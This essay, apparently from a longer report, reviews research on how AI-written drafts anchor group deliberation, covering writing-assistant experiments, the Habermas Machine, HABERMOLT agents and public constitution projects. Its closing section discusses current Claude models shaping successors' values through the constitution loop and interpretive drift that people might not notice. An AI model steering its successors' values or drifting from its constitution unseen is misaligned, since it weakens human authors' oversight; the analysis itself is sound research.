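Four scientists agreed that the draft had anchored them, three disagreed and six were neutral. Their answers can't settle whether it did, because people may deny an influence that affected them. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents as strongly as they influenced students. The students admitted it, but the agents mostly denied it. The climate project also had no control group, so nobody knows what the same scientists would have written without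 the assistant.

### Why warnings failed

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have protected people from misinformation.

Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside the biased text. Röttger and colleagues had tried something close to this with another 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before they edited the model's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. Depending on the group, they read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, that it tends to make writing clearer, or both. No message reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. The experiment did not test whether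 the writers' opinions changed.

Telling people that an AI wrote a text may not make them edit it much more. Hazra and colleagues found that revealing the source of abstracts led researchers to edit the human-written ones less but had little effect on their editing of the AI-written ones.

The peer reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study overcame a false first impression, but they had received a specific correction. The warnings about AI were general, and a reader who is told that a text is biased but finds every sentence reasonable has nothing to correct. A "written with AI" notice on a draft constitution would probably fail for the same reason. Naming a missing option might work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

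### From essays to value frameworks

A real drafting body differs from these experiments in ways that could make a draft's influence weaker or stronger.

Most AI drafts will favor one view less strongly and less consistently than the suggestions in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, because nobody has told the model to take a side. Raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences suggested in that experiment supported the intended view. The control groups also wrote without suggestions, whereas a panel without an AI draft would often start from a human one. Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human-written paragraphs by showing them to nearly 8,000 readers. The AI-assisted ones moved opinions only 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale, and 2.9 points further where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Much of an AI draft's influence may therefore come from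 its being a draft rather than from AI having written it.

Higher stakes should help too. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when the text matters to them, and the climate scientists did correct important claims. Participants in the essay experiments also worked alone, while members of a panel can object to a slanted clause if one of them notices the slant.

Other differences could make the effect stronger. Like a default, a draft probably has more influence where people have no settled view, and fewer people have a settled view on when an AI model should refuse a request than on the death penalty. A complete draft also sets the structure and the list of topics, which short suggestions do not, and the organisers usually appear to have approved it.

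Small individual shifts can also add up when everyone works from the same draft. Suppose a panel of 11 votes on a clause, and each member independently has a 45 percent chance of voting yes. The clause wins a majority 37 percent of the time. If the draft raises each member's chance to 55 percent, a ten-point rise like the one in Jakesch's survey, the clause wins 63 percent of the time. In an assembly of 101, the same shift raises the clause's chance from 16 to 84 percent, because individual differences even out in a larger group while a shared push remains. The effect is much smaller when opinion isn't closely divided. If each member's chance rises from 20 to 30 percent, the clause's chance in the panel of 11 rises only from 1 to 8 percent. Real members also talk to each other before voting, so their votes aren't independent.

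The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after people wrote. The shift might fade within weeks, or repeated use of an assistant might strengthen it. If an assembly reads a draft and votes the same weekend, even a brief shift could affect the vote, and the adopted text stays in force even if members later change their minds. A body that meets over several months has more time for the effect to wear off, but its members also keep rereading the draft, which could renew the effect.

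## Deliberation led by an AI mediator

Premise 3 is that group deliberation does not undo the changes a draft causes. Experiments with writing assistants can't test this, because their participants worked alone. The best-known experiments in which groups judged and revised AI-written text used the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports these experiments.

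The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, in groups of up to five. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the topics included immigration, climate change and universal childcare. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the country's demographics.

### How the Habermas Machine works

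Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which took about 15 minutes per question.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
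3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's written opinion.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the candidates that do best in this simulated election.
5. The members rank those candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the first group statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the opinions, the first statement and the critiques to write and select revised candidates, which the members rank again.
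8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election uses a form of ranked-choice voting called the Schulze method. If one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, that candidate wins. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | Lower the age to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
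| Members 3 and 4 | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age to 16 |
| Member 5 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 | Lower the age to 16 |

The compromise on local elections beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one member likes it best. If the first model had not written the compromise, keeping the age at 18 would have won, also by three to two. The counting rule treats all five members equally in both cases, but the result still depends on which candidates that model wrote.

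In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that voters can feel poorly represented by the candidates even when votes are counted fairly. The original system checked that the model didn't propose identical candidates, but had no other mechanism to make them diverse. Members couldn't put their own text on the ballot. The model therefore had a kind of agenda control, though members could push back through their critiques.

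When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The model that predicted rankings was small and dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on people's real rankings. An institution that pastes its members' opinions into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a compromise is using a different system and can't assume it will get the same results.

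### What critiques changed

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56 percent to 44, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. However, the mediators were untrained and came from the same pool as the participants, so the result shows that the machine was somewhat better at this task than an ordinary person, but not how it would compare with a professional facilitator.

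The critiques are more relevant to premise 3, because they gave members a chance to correct the AI's text. Members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. This might have been only because members had put more time and effort into the revised statements, but those statements still did better when the researchers controlled for this. So the revisions probably responded to what members wrote.

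A preference for the revised statement doesn't tell us how much the first statement still influenced the group, because members could prefer the revision whether anchoring was strong or absent. Suppose a group would have settled on 7, on a 0 to 10 scale, without an AI draft. The first AI statement is at 3, and the revision after the critiques is at 4. Every member whose own view is 4 or higher prefers the revision, so it wins easily, but it is still three points from where the group would have ended up on its own.

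One session published with the study, from a variant that compared several versions of the system, shows what this could look like. A group of five considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement was mainly against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, which no member had suggested. After the critiques, the revised candidates all differed from that statement only in minor details. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote.

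This resembles the free water bills in Porto Alegre, where ChatGPT added a proposal and the councillor kept it. The members may just have thought the new idea was good, and a single session can't show how often this happens. But it shows that a mediator can add an option as well as summarise the ones people bring, and that the addition can remain after one round of criticism.

### Why the groups converged

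Members often changed their minds during the process, and their groups ended up less divided. To test whether this came just from learning what others thought, the researchers had some participants read one another's opinions without mediation. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that these participants' views did not shift significantly.

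Groups in which a human mediator's statement beat the AI's also moved markedly towards the majority view, which suggests that the mediation process caused the convergence, rather than the kind of mediator. Members of mediated groups read a statement meant to represent all of them, ranked it against others and explained what was wrong with it, while other people only read a list of opinions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the statement from the effect of ranking and critiquing it.

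If a statement written by a person has about the same effect as one written by an AI, replacing an AI mediator with a person wouldn't remove the influence of a shared text. Röttger's group found that AI-assisted paragraphs were only slightly more persuasive than human ones, which is consistent with this possibility. An AI mediator could still have influence on a larger scale, because one model can serve thousands of groups.

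It is less clear whether the process also caused narrowing. Everyone recorded an opinion before seeing any AI text, so the model received the full range of opinions. But the members never spoke to each other, an arrangement mediators call a caucus. They saw each other's arguments only through the model's group statements, so an argument that every candidate statement left out would not have reached anyone else.

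The convergence could also partly reflect a slant in the mediator. In the assembly of 200 people, different groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. This may have happened because the same good arguments convinced people in each group, or because the mediator leaned the same way in every group.

Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. They used text embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The embeddings let them estimate where a group statement fell between the opinions for and against a proposal.

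The result is reassuring about biases that vary between groups. If the machine had favoured different sides in different groups, and members had followed it, the test should have found a correlation between its bias and their shift in opinion. A constant bias is harder to detect this way. Suppose every statement on a topic is one point closer to "yes" than the group's own opinions, and every group then moves half a point towards "yes". The bias has caused the entire shift, but the two are not correlated across groups because neither varies. The test also covers positions, not reasons, so it would miss a statement that took a balanced position but left out the minority's best argument.

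### How close this comes to deliberating over a draft

In this procedure, people write down their own view before they see any AI text, which is a strong protection against anchoring that the writing experiments lacked. Organisers can also compare these early opinions with later views. Writing first also removes much of the advantage of speaking first that Rafiee Rad and colleagues found in their simulation, since every member's original view reaches the mediator unaltered.

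AI still shaped what came before and after those opinions. A language model generated the candidate questions, so it influenced what the groups discussed. AI also wrote every option on the ballot. A member who disliked every option could rank them and criticise the winner, but could not vote for something else.

More importantly, the AI wrote the first group statement from opinions the members had already given, whereas a panel writing a constitution may receive a complete draft before anyone has said anything. The two situations are more alike once members start critiquing the statement, because both groups are then revising an AI-written text. But the study compared the first statement with its revision. It didn't randomly assign different first statements to comparable groups, which would be necessary to test whether the starting text affects the outcome.

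The members also did not deliberate in the sense relevant to premise 3. Those who reject the premise hope that somebody at the table will notice what is missing and persuade the others. In a caucus, a member who notices an omission can tell only the mediator, and the other members hear about it only if the revision includes it. A panel that talks face to face might correct a draft better than these groups could, or it might do worse, because members would also be influenced by whoever spoke first. The Habermas Machine experiments therefore do not settle premise 3, though they do show that groups can improve an AI text by criticising it.

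Surveys after the sessions can't close this gap. Most of the time, participants felt they had affected the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But most people in the autocomplete experiments denied being influenced, even though the researchers measured an influence.

### The appearance of objectivity

Political philosophers Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*. They argue that participants' trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and how the researchers tuned the model. They want research on how the perception of objectivity affects what groups decide.

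The choice of ranking method is not neutral. Suppose five members rate two statements out of 10. Statement A gets 9 from four members and 1 from the fifth, while statement B gets 6 from everyone. A system that maximises average satisfaction picks A, which averages 7.4 against B's 6. A also wins a vote by four to one. But a system that protects the most dissatisfied member picks B, because its lowest rating is 6 and A's is 1.

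The developers know this. In 2022 they tried both rules, and others in between, in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. They later switched to rankings, because adding up ratings treats one person's 9 as equal to another's and rewards people who exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues present the counting rule as a transparent setting that organisers can adjust, for example to amplify minority voices. This is an advantage over a chatbot whose weighting nobody can inspect. But participants who rate a statement as "unbiased" aren't endorsing a particular rule, and most of them probably don't know that someone had to choose one.

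Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, says in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people may examine a machine's statements less critically if they believe those statements are inherently fairer. Earlier research on anchoring would describe this as treating the statement as a reliable hint. The danger arises only if people know or guess that a machine wrote the statement, and some react in the opposite way. The developers worry about algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's output even when it is better than a human's. A panel could easily include members with each attitude, and the draft would then have the most influence on those who trusted it most.

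The developers suggest explaining clearly how the system works, showing participants the rankings it has predicted for them, and letting them correct mistakes. Those measures would address much of the complaint about misunderstanding. It is less clear whether they would reduce the statement's influence, because warnings had little effect in the writing experiments.

Sætra's main objection is that it is misguided to call the process deliberation when people never meet and the machine optimises the wording of a statement until they accept it. The study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with, so the result may be a compromise in wording that leaves the conflict unchanged. He thinks disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a position.

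Tessler and colleagues accept that a digital caucus loses much of what builds trust and empathy. They reply that privacy may let people say what they really think, since nobody will judge them for it, and that resolving a conflict may require trust, whereas other groups mainly need to agree on a text. They also point out that participants often reported learning about the issue and about other people's views. AI mediation also doesn't have to keep people apart. On Stanford's online deliberation platform, which they cite, people talked by video and rated discussions run by an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human moderator.

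A value framework falls between these two kinds of task. The group has to produce a text, but people who later apply it to unforeseen cases need to know what the group disagreed about. If a group statement hides a conflict behind wording everyone can accept, the conflict returns with the first hard case. The system could avoid this by including both the points of agreement and the points of disagreement in the statement, which the developers list as one form of common ground.

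### Agreement and vagueness

The developers expect blandness to be a greater danger in large groups. They found the statements informative in groups of five, but warn that seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short texts with very little content.

The proposed solution is to aggregate opinions in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The mediator would then look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten statements that result. People could inspect the text at every stage, which would be much easier than checking one statement against a thousand opinions.

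However, the seating could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents share a view, and the organisers happen to seat one of them at each table. If a table's statement usually omits a view that only one member in ten holds, the view may be missing from all 100 statements and therefore from the later stages. If the same 100 people fill ten tables of their own, the view will appear in ten statements. Nobody has yet tested how often such losses would occur.

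*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on vagueness from a public platform of the same name, which borrows its approach from the Habermas Machine. The study compared ten ways of producing a single group statement from the same opinions, across ten deliberations. Two AI judges scored how concrete each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a fully drafted policy. They also estimated whether each participant would prefer the statement to a baseline that a model had written in one attempt.

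The platform's method, in which candidates compete in an election, did best on the second measure but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for concreteness from the two judges. A model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some people will reject. The judges disagreed about how well the specific statement would do, which weakens the evidence for this. One estimated that it would beat the baseline only 26 percent of the time, and the other estimated 87 percent. Still, both judges' scores suggest that the election produced statements closer to principles than to rules. A panel that wants a constitution to settle actual cases would have to add much of the detail itself.

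### Who gets left out of a summary

Many consultations use AI to summarise what the public said, which is a simpler job than mediation. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 models on this task. They collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. The models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

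To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model to predict ratings from 4,500 other people. Each person wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. The model's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), but the best general-purpose model the researchers compared it with reached about 0.20.

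The summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then stopped improving. To test how well the models represented minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers think the gap was larger on tariffs because minority responses were scarce and therefore easier to overlook. Both gaps are small, but so are the differences between models, whose overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

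According to the study's abstract, models are also biased by the order in which they receive the opinions. That would be a form of anchoring within the summary, but the results sections cover only the number of opinions, topic, question type, model size and minority views. The evidence for neglect of minorities is therefore much better than the evidence for order bias.

The Habermas Machine produced what looks like the opposite result. In its first statements, minority opinions had about as much weight as their share of the group, and after the critiques they had more. According to Data Phoenix, the researchers hypothesize that people in the minority criticize a proportional first statement, and the machine then revises it in response.

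Several differences between the two systems could explain why one neglects minorities and the other favours them. The most important is probably that the Habermas Machine gives people in the minority a second chance, and they have the most reason to use it. Someone whose view disappears from a summary of 1,000 comments usually has no such chance, and may never see the summary. The mediator also selects its statements by predicting how every member would rank them, while the summarising models were only instructed to write an overall summary. Group size matters too, because it is easier to lose the view of one commenter in a thousand than that of one dissenter in a group of five.

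The studies also measured different things, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues asked how well a summary reflected each person's view. If 900 people hold one view and 100 hold another, a summary that gives the first view nine tenths of its space and the second one tenth is exactly proportional, which is the standard that the Habermas Machine's first statements met. But people in the minority will find much less of their own opinion in it than people in the majority will. A proportional summary could therefore still produce a gap like the one in the benchmark, and part of that gap may reflect majority rule rather than a fault in the models.

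A summary of this kind gives the minority's arguments less space. If a model writes a value framework from it, the imbalance carries over into the draft, and a panel that starts from the draft has no sign that anything is missing. Participants' critiques in the Habermas Machine process can restore these arguments, provided that the people who hold them take part. An organiser who drops the critiques to save time removes the step that helped minorities most.

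### When AI also writes the opinions

The HABERMOLT platform drops a different step, the one where people write down their own view before they see an AI draft. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and deliberates for them. The agent can join a discussion without telling its user, write an opinion from its notes and rank the candidate statements. This makes it possible to take part in many more deliberations, and users can inspect and change everything later.

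Of the 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one of those drafts. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may not have looked, even though the platform sent a weekly email about an action that needed review. A default effect would also lead to few revisions. The platform has no record of what the users would have written themselves, so nobody can say how many of the opinions were wrong.

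Opinions were also more alike when the agents worked without their users. Low and colleagues found that the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 when they wrote after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on other systems, probably with a wider range of models, produced equally similar opinions. Longer notes about the user did not make opinions more distinctive either.

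Only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and people who make time for one may already have more unusual views. Even so, we would expect this pattern if a model fills gaps in what it knows about a person with its own usual answer. This would narrow the range of views before any group statement was written, and even a fair election among the candidate statements could not restore it. Interviewing people about the specific topic seems to recover some of the lost variety.

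Correcting an agent afterwards is less effective. When a user edits an opinion, the agent's notes usually change too, and its later contributions reflect the correction. But the opinions it has already submitted to similar deliberations stay the same until the user finds and revises each one.

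## Constitutions for AI models written with the public or with the models

Companies that build language models have involved members of the public and the models themselves in writing the models' constitutions. None of these projects gave comparable groups different starting texts, so none can measure anchoring. But the organisers published enough detail to show where an early text could have influenced the result.

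### How a suggestion became a training principle

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting 75 principles.

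One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators changed to "The AI should never sexually harass users" before other participants voted on it. The organisers then reworded it again because Anthropic's training method needs instructions for choosing between two responses. The final principle favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant had wanted to forbid an act, but the principle is about how users would see a response.

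The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submitted statements alone, using criteria agreed beforehand, and rejected most of them, keeping 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, but also rules it considered technically impossible, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that some of these decisions were subjective and that reasonable people could disagree with them.

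To choose among the 275, the organisers used software that sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It then gave each statement a score:

score = estimated share of group A that agrees × estimated share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 86 percent of each group agreed, it scored 0.74 and passed. If 95 percent of the larger group agreed but only half of the smaller one did, it scored 0.48 and failed, although about 79 percent of all voters supported it. This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes nearly everything people seriously disagree about. Some of the surviving principles are very vague. One favours the "most acceptable" response, and another the "most worthwhile" one.

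The organisers used Anthropic's existing constitution to decide how many public statements to accept. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then accepted the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they didn't know whether training would work with a text of a very different length. They then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles.

Anthropic also reused existing prompts to train one model on the public constitution and another on its own. For each prompt, an AI grader judged which of two responses fitted a principle better. Anthropic later said that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to them. A principle about disability, for example, has little effect if no prompt involves disability. The company's earlier choices therefore affected the length, format and application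 of the public constitution, even if they never influenced a participant's opinion.

### Whether the seed statements mattered

Before voting began, the organisers put 21 seed statements on Polis as examples. They had tried the process without seeds, but participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules. Seven of the seeds were inspired by Anthropic's constitution. To cover a wider range of views, the organisers wrote others, including one that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

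Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. We can check this with some arithmetic. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each. If Polis had shown them statements at random, and the 275 included the seeds, the average participant would have seen

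34 × 21 ÷ 275 ≈ 2.6 seeds

and only about 6 percent of participants would have seen none. (The published totals imply 38 votes each rather than 34, which would raise the average to 2.9.) Polis doesn't choose statements purely at random, so the true figures may differ, but most participants probably saw at least one seed.

The first participants saw far more seeds because the organisers required people to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, or to vote on everything available if there were fewer than 30. The first person to arrive therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything. Later participants saw what the early ones had written and could have picked up ideas from the seeds indirectly, so the 6 percent who saw no seeds wouldn't make a good control group.

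Participants might also have trusted the seeds less if they had known who helped write them. The instructions described the rules as "contributed by people like you" and didn't mention that researchers at an AI company had helped write the first ones.

But participants who saw a seed weren't necessarily influenced by it. They could vote against it and then propose something unrelated, or nothing. The final constitution gives some indirect evidence about the seeds' influence. It repeats wording from nine of the 21 seeds (43 percent), sometimes merged with participants' own statements. The cut-off was slightly above the median score, so a little under half of all statements passed, and the seeds did no better than the rest.

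How controversial a seed was seems to have mattered much more. The organisers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, and the final text repeats the wording of none of them, although it has a differently worded principle on conspiracy theories. It repeats nine of the other 13. Five of those nine were inspired by Anthropic's constitution, but they are rules most people would accept from anyone, such as not endorsing torture.

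The seeds could still have affected the wording of the final text or which ideas people thought of. The instructions invited participants to add a rule if a good one was missing, and the moderators removed duplicates. Someone who wanted the AI to oppose torture had little reason to write that rule in their own words if it was already among the seeds. Because the organisers didn't randomise the seeds, we can't tell which of the nine ideas participants would have raised on their own.

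People wrote the 21 seed examples, so even strong evidence that the seeds influenced the result would apply to starting texts in general, not to AI drafts in particular. The moderators removed three-quarters of the submissions, so they probably had more opportunity to shape the result than the people who wrote the seeds.

### What the public kept and what it changed

The organisers estimated that the public constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly half of their concepts and values. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two texts together. The principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both, and it entered the public process as a seed statement.

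Anthropic's first example of a public principle similar to one of its own concerns human rights and equal treatment. That principle began as a seed statement inspired by the company's constitution, so the overlap partly reflects what the organisers put in. Huang and colleagues describe the public's principles as largely "self-generated", apart from one resembling Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But the principle against torture, slavery and cruelty can also be traced through a seed statement to Anthropic's constitution, and from there to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Still, only five of the 75 principles came from company-inspired seeds, so the seeds can't explain most of the overlap, and widely shared values are a likelier explanation.

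Participants also went beyond what the organisers gave them. The public constitution includes a principle that responses should suit people with disabilities, which no seed mentioned and Anthropic's constitution did not specifically address. They extended a seed about balance on controversial political issues to objectivity on every topic. Four of Anthropic's principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, and one seed contained a similar idea, but the public constitution has no equivalent, possibly because every participant was American.

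Anthropic trained the two models identically except for the constitution. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories that the researchers tested.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that an overlap of only half leaves substantial divergence. He criticises Anthropic for publishing a much longer constitution in 2026 that does not mention the experiment. He also worries that such a thorough document seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. If he is right, a finished constitution could discourage alternatives even among people who had no part in writing it.

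### When models write the options

In Collective Constitutional AI, people wrote every statement that participants voted on. In a later OpenAI project, language models wrote the options. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave feedback relevant to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants didn't review the Spec itself. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the materials in more detail.

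1. The researchers prepared artificial user requests based on principles in the Spec that reasonable people might dispute.
2. A model generated different views on the ideal response to each request, then wrote responses that reflected those views.
3. Participants ranked four responses to each request and explained their choices.
4. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Spec, and the researchers looked for disagreements with the participants.
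5. In one version of the next step, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested which ones brought its ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.
6. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered the proposals and decided which to adopt.

Participants agreed with the model's Spec-based rankings about 80 percent of the time, which suggests that the Spec matches many people's preferences among the responses they saw. But AI had written every option, as on the Habermas Machine's ballot. The requests also came from topics already in the Spec, so the process was unlikely to find a topic the Spec had missed.

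Model-written options are a form of agenda control, and there is evidence that they can hide differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. When the options were too alike, researchers couldn't learn how people differed, even in two of the most important ways that values vary around the world. Prompting models to make the options deliberately different helped. OpenAI's method also asked for different viewpoints before generating responses, but a model supplied those viewpoints too.

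AI also had a large role in turning people's feedback into changes. The automated method missed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher who reviewed the feedback noticed this. OpenAI expects that researchers won't be able to review feedback this way once many more people take part. The company acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, who therefore couldn't correct any misreadings.

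Participants could contribute their own criteria for a good response, but the design treated these differently from the ready-made ones. For each request, everyone rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own, but nobody else saw those. Hitzig and colleagues calculated how much each criterion counted towards a response's score as follows:

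contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This is reasonable, since one person's opinion is weaker evidence of what a group wants. But the organisers had prevented anyone else from supporting that person's idea, so a criterion could count for less simply because it wasn't on the original list.

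Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list, with at most four compatible criteria per request. They used a language model and human review to merge similar criteria and remove conflicts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request to explain the relevant Islamic context. The short list dropped that request but kept one for simple analogies. In a follow-up study, the two lists predicted about equally well which of two responses a person would prefer, even though the short list covered fewer of the reasons behind those preferences. Scores based on either list were right slightly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

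*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Duke University that gives people's own words a larger role. The method starts from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another, and from their written accounts of the values AI should follow. A language model turns these into candidate principles, software groups similar ones, and the model summarises the most typical principles in each group. The software then selects from the summaries.

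People's stated reasons can correct a model's guesses about their preferences. In one example, a user wrote a sentence containing nonsense words, and a rater preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model might infer that people like detail, but the rater had objected to the shorter one's dismissive tone.

The model can still change what people meant. One person wrote that the AI should not "show me any vile or unethical responses", and the model turned this personal preference into a rule that AI should not provide such responses to anyone. In a survey, people preferred the constitution from this method to one that a model had inferred from preferences without the reasons for them. But a model had worded both constitutions, so the survey couldn't show whether people would have preferred one written by humans.

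Most of these methods remove disagreement before producing a final text. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes recording it instead, by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The proposal is for models that countries build for themselves, and the paper warns that a country without its own constitution may adopt the norms of the leading AI companies by default. In simulations, the process still worked when half of the citizens were bad actors, provided that 75 percent of the deliberating body meant well. The simulations tested resistance to sabotage, not whether labelling a clause "contested" would make people more willing to change it.

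### A model that comments on its own constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution involves AI more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, alongside Anthropic's staff. The company also asks current models for feedback on the document and uses Claude to help train its successors. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution explains some of this. These practices form a loop in which current models can influence the values of later ones.

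1. Anthropic's staff work on a version of the constitution and ask existing Claude models for input.
2. Claude uses the resulting text to produce training data. This includes material that explains the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses.
3. Anthropic trains new models on this data.
4. Anthropic can then ask the new models to comment on the next version.

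Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, discussed the loop in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He said that Claude had contributed as a collaborator and that the team had also asked whether it had requests for the document. He also said that Claude has to interpret the constitution to produce training data from it, so if the text tells Claude to be ethical, "ethical" in one sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean while producing that data. He compared this to how courts determine what the US Constitution means in practice.

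People could therefore choose every word of a constitution and still leave a model to decide much of what it means in practice. This also applies when the public writes the constitution. In Collective Constitutional AI, people wrote the principles, but an AI grader decided which responses fitted them.

The loop could make an early version of the constitution harder to change. Carlsmith distinguishes between a model that obeys whatever its constitution currently requires and one that has adopted the constitution's values as its own, which is what Anthropic is aiming for. He compares the second kind of model to a person who keeps the values they were raised with even if their mother later changes her mind. Such a model would probably judge a proposed revision by the values it learned from the previous version.

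In a hypothetical example, the current constitution puts a rule at 4 on a scale of caution from 0 to 10, and the human authors now want 8. They ask a model trained on the current version, which recommends 4, and they move a quarter of the way towards its advice. The new rule is

8 − ¼ × (8 − 4) = 7

If the authors still want 8 next time, the model trained on the new rule recommends 7, and they settle on 7.75. The old version slows the change but doesn't prevent it, because the authors keep their own view. If they gradually adopt the model's view instead, they may never reach 8.

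A change in how a model interprets a clause could be harder to notice than an edit to the text. Suppose each generation of the model applies a clause 0.2 points more strictly than the last and produces training data to match. After five generations, the model would apply the clause one point more strictly, though nobody had edited it. Asking the latest model whether the clause was still clear might not help, since it would have learned the new interpretation. People could catch the change by comparing how different generations handle the same cases. Nobody has shown that this kind of drift has happened to Claude.

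Anthropic could test for such effects. Carlsmith suggests having Claude rewrite its constitution and training a new model on the result, then letting that model write the next constitution and train its own successor. Researchers could see whether the texts became strange or possibly wiser. Comparing these texts with a series that people revised without a model's help would show how much the models had contributed to the changes.

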